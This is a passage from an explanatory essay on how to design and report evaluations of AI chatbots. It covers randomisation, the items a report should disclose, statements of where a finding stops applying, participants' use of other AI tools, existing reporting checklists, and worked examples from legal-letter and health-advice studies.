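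Even with such outcomes, a diary can make a useful check look harmful. Suppose the manager writes 40 routine letters with one system, and two of them contain a fault (5%). She has a second system check 20 difficult letters, and two of those still contain a fault after the check (10%). The checked letters have a higher fault rate, but without the check four of them might have been faulty.

She could avoid this by tossing a coin for each letter to decide whether the second system checks it. If the check reduces the share of faulty letters from 15% to 5%, she would need about 140 letters with it and 140 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would need far fewer if a lawyer examined each draft before and after the check. But that comparison would miss any change in her own behaviour, such as reading drafts less carefully because she knows a second system will check them.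 To include this effect, she would have to toss the coin before she reads the draft.

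## What a report should say about its reach

If the personnel manager published the results of her coin-toss trial, colleagues at other companies would want to know whether a second system would catch invented rulings for them too. Knowing that checking cut the share of faulty letters from 15% to 5% wouldn't be enough. They would also need to know which two products she used and when, what kind of letters she wrote, and whether she looked up rulings in a legal database as well. She can note all this in a few lines during the trial, but a year later she may not be able to reconstruct it.

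### Seven items for any evaluation

The examples in the table come from the April study of employment-law questions and its extension to ten chatbots.

| What to report | Example | Inference it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, date and access route | The dated version name, the days of the test, and "through the API" | From the test to a later version or to an app |
| Settings and harness | Web search off, no system prompt, one attempt per question, two lawyers as graders | From this score to a score from another test |
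| How the researchers chose the models, and which they left out | The most used chatbot of each of eleven developers, minus one that refused legal questions | From the tested models to others |
| The result for each model | Ten rates of invented rulings, not only their average | From the average to the one model a reader uses |
| The spread between models | The standard deviation, a prediction interval and the number of model families | From the tested models to the next one |
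| The population the claim is meant for | General-purpose chatbots on sale in spring 2026 | From the sample to the general claim |
| Where the authors expect the finding to fail | Products that check citations against a legal database | From the test conditions to the reader's own |

The first two items matter even to someone who only wants to compare two published scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the software that runs the test. Anyone who compared one of these scores with another model's might have been comparing test software as much as models.

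The settings include the grader. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a risk met in that work: the evaluation stops working if a company retires the model that grades the answers. If a report names the grader's version and includes some answers graded by people, a later team can test a replacement. NFHA's staff also read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed, so a report should say how many answers people checked.

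Evaluators often revise their prompts or scoring rules after they see the first results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of government bodies, advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would show readers whether evaluators made ten rounds of revisions to improve one model's results and only one round for its competitors.

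Authors seldom lose anything by naming the models they left out. Motger and colleagues reported that they excluded Perplexity's Sonar because it broke the required format. Without that disclosure, readers couldn't see that the remaining sample may look too consistent. Readers also need to know how authors obtained the scores of the models they compare with their own. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a type of equation faster than conventional methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the conventional methods perform. A team that reruns a competitor's model can print the competitor's published score next to the score from its rerun, so that readers can see any large difference.

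A report should also state what each average is taken over. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that do scientific work, recommends this. If one chatbot invented a ruling in 10% of its 1,000 answers and another did so in 40% of its 100 answers, the average rate is 12.7% over answers and 25% over chatbots. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "the average rate" can't tell which one the report gives.

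A report on several models should say whether its confidence intervals are for new questions, the average model or the next model. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That interval is for similar questions put to the same model.

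### Saying where a finding should stop

Psychologists call the last two items in the table "constraints on generality". In 2017, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of them. In it, the authors define the population they think the finding covers. They also say which features of the participants, materials, procedure and historical moment they believe the finding depends on, and which they believe make no difference.

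A failed replication is easier to interpret when the original report states the limits within which the effect should hold. If another team doesn't find the effect within those limits, that is evidence against the original claim, whereas a failure outside them may only show where the effect ends.

The idea needs little adaptation for AI, since models can simply join participants and materials on the list. The group that tested web search in ten chatbots could write:

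> We expect web search to reduce invented rulings in general-purpose chatbots that otherwise cite cases from memory. We expect little or no reduction in products that already check citations against a legal database. We do not think the result depends on the exact wording of the questions. We have no evidence about questions outside employment law.

Authors who state where their results should hold may be wrong, but other teams can test their claims. If they claim that an effect persists when the questions are reworded, a team that rewords the questions and sees the effect vanish has evidence against the claim. The more usual sentence, "our results may not generalise to other models", is true of every study, so no result could refute it. It also doesn't help readers decide whether their own model is an exception.

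### When participants have other AI tools

Studies of people need four more items:

- which other AI systems the participants used, including AI summaries in search results, which many people won't count unless someone asks
- for which parts of the task they used them
- whether the researchers allowed, discouraged or blocked other systems, and how they checked
- what share of the work the researchers could see.

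Without the first three, a reader can't tell which of two effects a trial has measured. Imagine that people write letters under four conditions:

| AI systems available | Letters without a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| System A only | 82% |
| Other systems only | 80% |
| System A and others | 84% |

Comparing the first two rows gives an improvement in letters of 12 percentage points, which is the effect of access to A for people who would otherwise have no AI. Comparing the last two gives 4 points, which is the effect of A when other systems remain available. This effect is smaller because the other systems already do much of what A does, and it could even be negative if A displaced a better system. An employer whose staff already use other chatbots should expect about 4 points rather than 12.

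Many trials will measure a mixture of the two. If the researchers forbid other systems but 40% of both groups use them anyway, the effect they measure is:

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points

(This assumes that people who break the rule are otherwise like the rest.) The 8.8 applies neither to people without other AI nor to people with it. If the report gives the 40%, readers at least know that the 8.8 is a mixture and that the effect is probably larger for people with no other AI.

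A report should also give both the share of people who had access to a model and the share who used it, because the average effect of access depends on how many people use the model. If only half of the people who receive A open it, the average effect of access in the first comparison falls from 12 points to 6, even though A helps those who use it as much as before.

Blocking other systems makes the first effect easier to measure, but it creates a situation that many users are never in. Either choice is fine as long as the researchers report it. The comparison group matters just as much, because "usual practice" meant no AI for nearly everyone in 2021 but may mean ChatGPT in 2026.

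The fourth item, the visible share of the work, limits what the researchers can say about how people worked. Logs of system A don't show what participants did in other systems. Screen recordings would, though people may behave differently when recorded. A short questionnaire after each task costs much less but depends on people's memory and on whether they noticed they were using AI. A sentence such as "our logs cover 60% of the prompts that participants reported" is imprecise, but it keeps readers from treating the logs as a full account.

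### What existing checklists ask for

Several organisations and research groups have written lists of what evaluators should report. The table compares three of them: the checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, ISED's guidance, and *Every Eval Ever*'s shared format for results.

| Item | Michaelov checklist | Canadian guidance | Shared format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, date, access route | Yes | Version only | Yes |
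| Settings and harness | Partly | Yes | Yes, where known |
| Choice of models | Only the choice of a closed model | No | No |
| Result for each model | No | No | Yes |
| Spread between models | No | Partly | No, but readers can calculate it from many records |
| Population of models | Only whether the paper generalises at all | Only the context of use | No |
| Where the finding should fail | No | Yes | No |
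| Participants' other AI tools | No | No | No |

The checklist by Michaelov and colleagues has three questions. The first is whether any main claim states, implies or assumes that a model behaves the same way beyond the study. Authors can answer "no" if they claim only that a system did something once, but they have to answer "yes" if they even credit a model with an ability or trait, since that implies it will behave the same way again. The second is whether each system is clearly identified, stable and available to others. The third is whether the authors had enough information about each system for the kind of claim they make.

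The first question is the most useful of the three because it makes authors notice that they are generalising. Researchers who called their paper "Language models are overconfident" would have to answer "yes", even if they thought they were only describing their data. But the checklist has no question about which models the claim covers. Someone who tested one open-weight model, recorded its exact version and had full access to its internals could pass all three questions and still write "language models" in the title.

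*Every Eval Ever* is a standard file format, with a public database, for the results of single test runs. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they work for the model's developer, which model, service and settings they used, and how to read the score (whether a high number is good, for instance). It can also include the answer to every question. Batzner and colleagues admitted a field only if someone already reported that information somewhere and most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score. This rule keeps the format practical but limits it to what people already report, and hardly anyone states a population.

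Two official guidance documents cover only automated tests. The first is NIST AI 800-2, which the US standards institute released as a draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to a comment by researchers at Princeton University, the draft's reporting section recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice, and calls for "qualified claims". The second document, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out, but its scope excludes how to interpret results and studies of whether AI improves people's work. Since neither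 document deals with experiments on people, neither can be expected to cover participants' other tools.

Medicine has had two more specialised guidelines since 2025. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or test language models for use in health care, and CHART is for studies that put health questions to chatbots and assess the answers. Both include items for the model's name and version, and CHART also includes items for when and how the researchers questioned it, so a paper that follows CHART should cover the first row of the table well. Both guidelines focus mainly on the performance of the model under study. A trial in which patients consult several chatbots would also need to report details of the other chatbots, which these guidelines were not designed to cover.

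Nearly all of these documents are meant for checking whether researchers properly described a test of a single model. They are therefore strongest on versions and settings, and weakest on the choice of models, how much results vary between models, and people who use more than one. Until one guideline covers all of these topics, authors can use whichever guideline their field requires and add a constraints-on-generality statement and the four items on participants' tools.

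### One headline and three possible studies

A hypothetical study of two chatbots, P and Q, is headlined "AI chatbots give unreliable health advice". The headline is too broad. "AI chatbots" includes every chatbot, "give" has no date, and "health advice" includes advice on both sunburn and chest pain. "Unreliable" could mean that the answers are wrong, dangerous or inconsistent from day to day. The right wording depends on what the researchers did.

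The team sends 200 written questions from a health advice line to both models through the API, once each and without web search. Doctors judge whether each answer could lead someone to delay care they need.

> In May 2026, doctors judged 12% of model P's answers and 28% of model Q's to be unsafe. We used the API, without web search, to ask both models 200 written questions from a health advice line. We did not test the apps based on these models, and we expect fewer unsafe answers when the models can search the web.

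The average of 20% does not appear, because it describes neither model and does not help predict the result for a third. With only two models, the prediction interval would be wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%.

**Repeated tests of the apps.** The team types the same questions into the free version of each app once a month for six months.

> Each month from January to June 2026, doctors judged 9% to 14% of answers from app P and 22% to 31% of answers from app Q unsafe. We cannot say whether Q's higher rate is due to its model or to other parts of the app.

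This version supports a claim about products over a period of time. That makes it better evidence for someone choosing between the two apps in July, but worse evidence about the models themselves. An update could still reverse the apps' ranking.

In a randomised trial, the team gives 600 adults descriptions of medical problems and asks whether they would see a doctor, go to hospital or stay at home. A third get access to P, a third to Q, and the rest use whatever they normally would. Everyone is allowed to use other AI systems.

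> Participants with access to chatbot P chose suitable care in 57% of cases, those with Q in 55%, and those who used their usual sources in 58%. All groups could use other AI systems, and 44% of the usual-sources group did. The trial was too small to rule out that P raises or lowers the rate of suitable choices by 8 percentage points.

Each person decides on one case, so the margin of error for each comparison is about 9.7 points. This result is an estimate of what access to P or Q adds for people who can already use other systems. It doesn't show that chatbots are useless, because nearly half of the comparison group used AI too. It also doesn't show that the chatbots' advice was unreliable, because they may have given good advice to people who left out a symptom or ignored the answer.

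Whether an error rate is acceptable can also depend on how the system is used. The Princeton researchers therefore recommend stating with each claim whether a person will check the system's work. A chatbot with 12% unsafe answers might still save time if a nurse reads every answer before it goes out, but that rate is alarming if patients act on the answers without that check.

These versions are all longer than the original, but they belong in an abstract, and a title can be accurate without all the details. "Unsafe answers to health questions from two AI models" would suit the first study and is three words longer than the headline.

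### How well evaluators report their results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) made the largest check of current practice in *Evaluation Cards*. They combined *Every Eval Ever* with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and looked at what was missing for about 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For ordinary tests, they checked whether a record included two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of an answer. For AI agents, they also checked for a description of the harness, the plan of the test and its limits.

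At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Developers seemed to leave out more than outsiders did. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had published results, the developers' records had none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' had 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

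These figures show what is missing from a shared database, but evaluators may have reported some of it elsewhere. For example, a developer may describe its settings in a technical report while the database contains only the score from a launch table. Outsiders' results may come more often from test software that logs settings automatically, which would explain part of their lead. Users also can't set a temperature on some leading models, so evaluators have no temperature setting to report for them.

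The paper's figure for benchmark documentation needs even more caution. The median benchmark had information in three of the 28 desired fields (10.7%). But much of this information came from a collection that had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no such description, and its low score may reflect gaps in the collection more than poor documentation by its authors. At least one of the 28 fields was also empty for every benchmark, because *Evaluation Cards* had just introduced it and it relied on voluntary entries.

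Readers today usually won't find the settings listed next to a score. The study doesn't cover the items that matter most for untested models, such as the intended population, or the tools that trial participants use.

### Objections to longer reports

Researchers already fill in many forms, and Reuel and colleagues say earlier documentation of this kind was not widely adopted because people had to enter the same information several times. Their own system therefore collects the information automatically from existing sources, accepts incomplete entries and offers two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings, while the summary view contains plain-language statements, for example that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

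Test software can automatically log versions, dates, settings and individual results, but the authors need to explain why they chose the model and where they think the finding will fail. That explanation takes a paragraph, and many readers will find it more useful than the temperature setting.

Time and money are stronger objections to *measuring* some of the items than to reporting them. Estimating the spread between models requires testing more models, which a small team may be unable to afford. That team can still write "we tested one model and don't know how much others differ", which tells readers how to treat the result. Asking participants about other AI tools takes a minute or two each, whereas recording and analysing their screens could take longer than the rest of the study. ISED suggests that the amount of disclosure should depend on the system's risks and potential impact, which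 seems reasonable here too. A trial of medical advice should probably include screen recordings, but a study of party invitations doesn't need them.

Authors also can't report what a company hides. Under the checklist by Michaelov and colleagues, researchers studying ChatGPT would normally have to answer "no" to the question about stability and justify their choice. But it is still useful to report that a setting is unknown, and *Every Eval Ever* records when a setting is missing instead of filling in a default. The test date also helps because, although it can't guarantee that a chatbot still behaves as it did, readers know not to rely on the old result if the company has since announced a new model.

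Some details are better kept private. Publishing successful attacks on a model could help criminals, and published test questions may end up in later models' training data. ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Tiered disclosure restricts which questions and methods outsiders can inspect, but it gives authors no reason to withhold the model's version or the population their claim covers.

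The last objection is that the tested models may be out of date before anyone reads the report. A sentence that gives the test date, such as "doctors judged 12% of P's answers in May 2026 to be unsafe", will still be true but less useful. The best remedy is to make the test easy to repeat. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle high-risk conversations about mental health, was designed for this. Its operators keep every rating, each version of the scoring rules and the history of how the raters reached agreement, so they can trace published results and run new models through the same test.

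The test's operators keep the patients' prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them. If the operators stopped running the test, outsiders would have to write their own prompts to continue it. When a grader has to be replaced during a long-running test, the operators can have the new grader reassess some old answers, so that readers can tell whether the chatbots have changed or only the grading.
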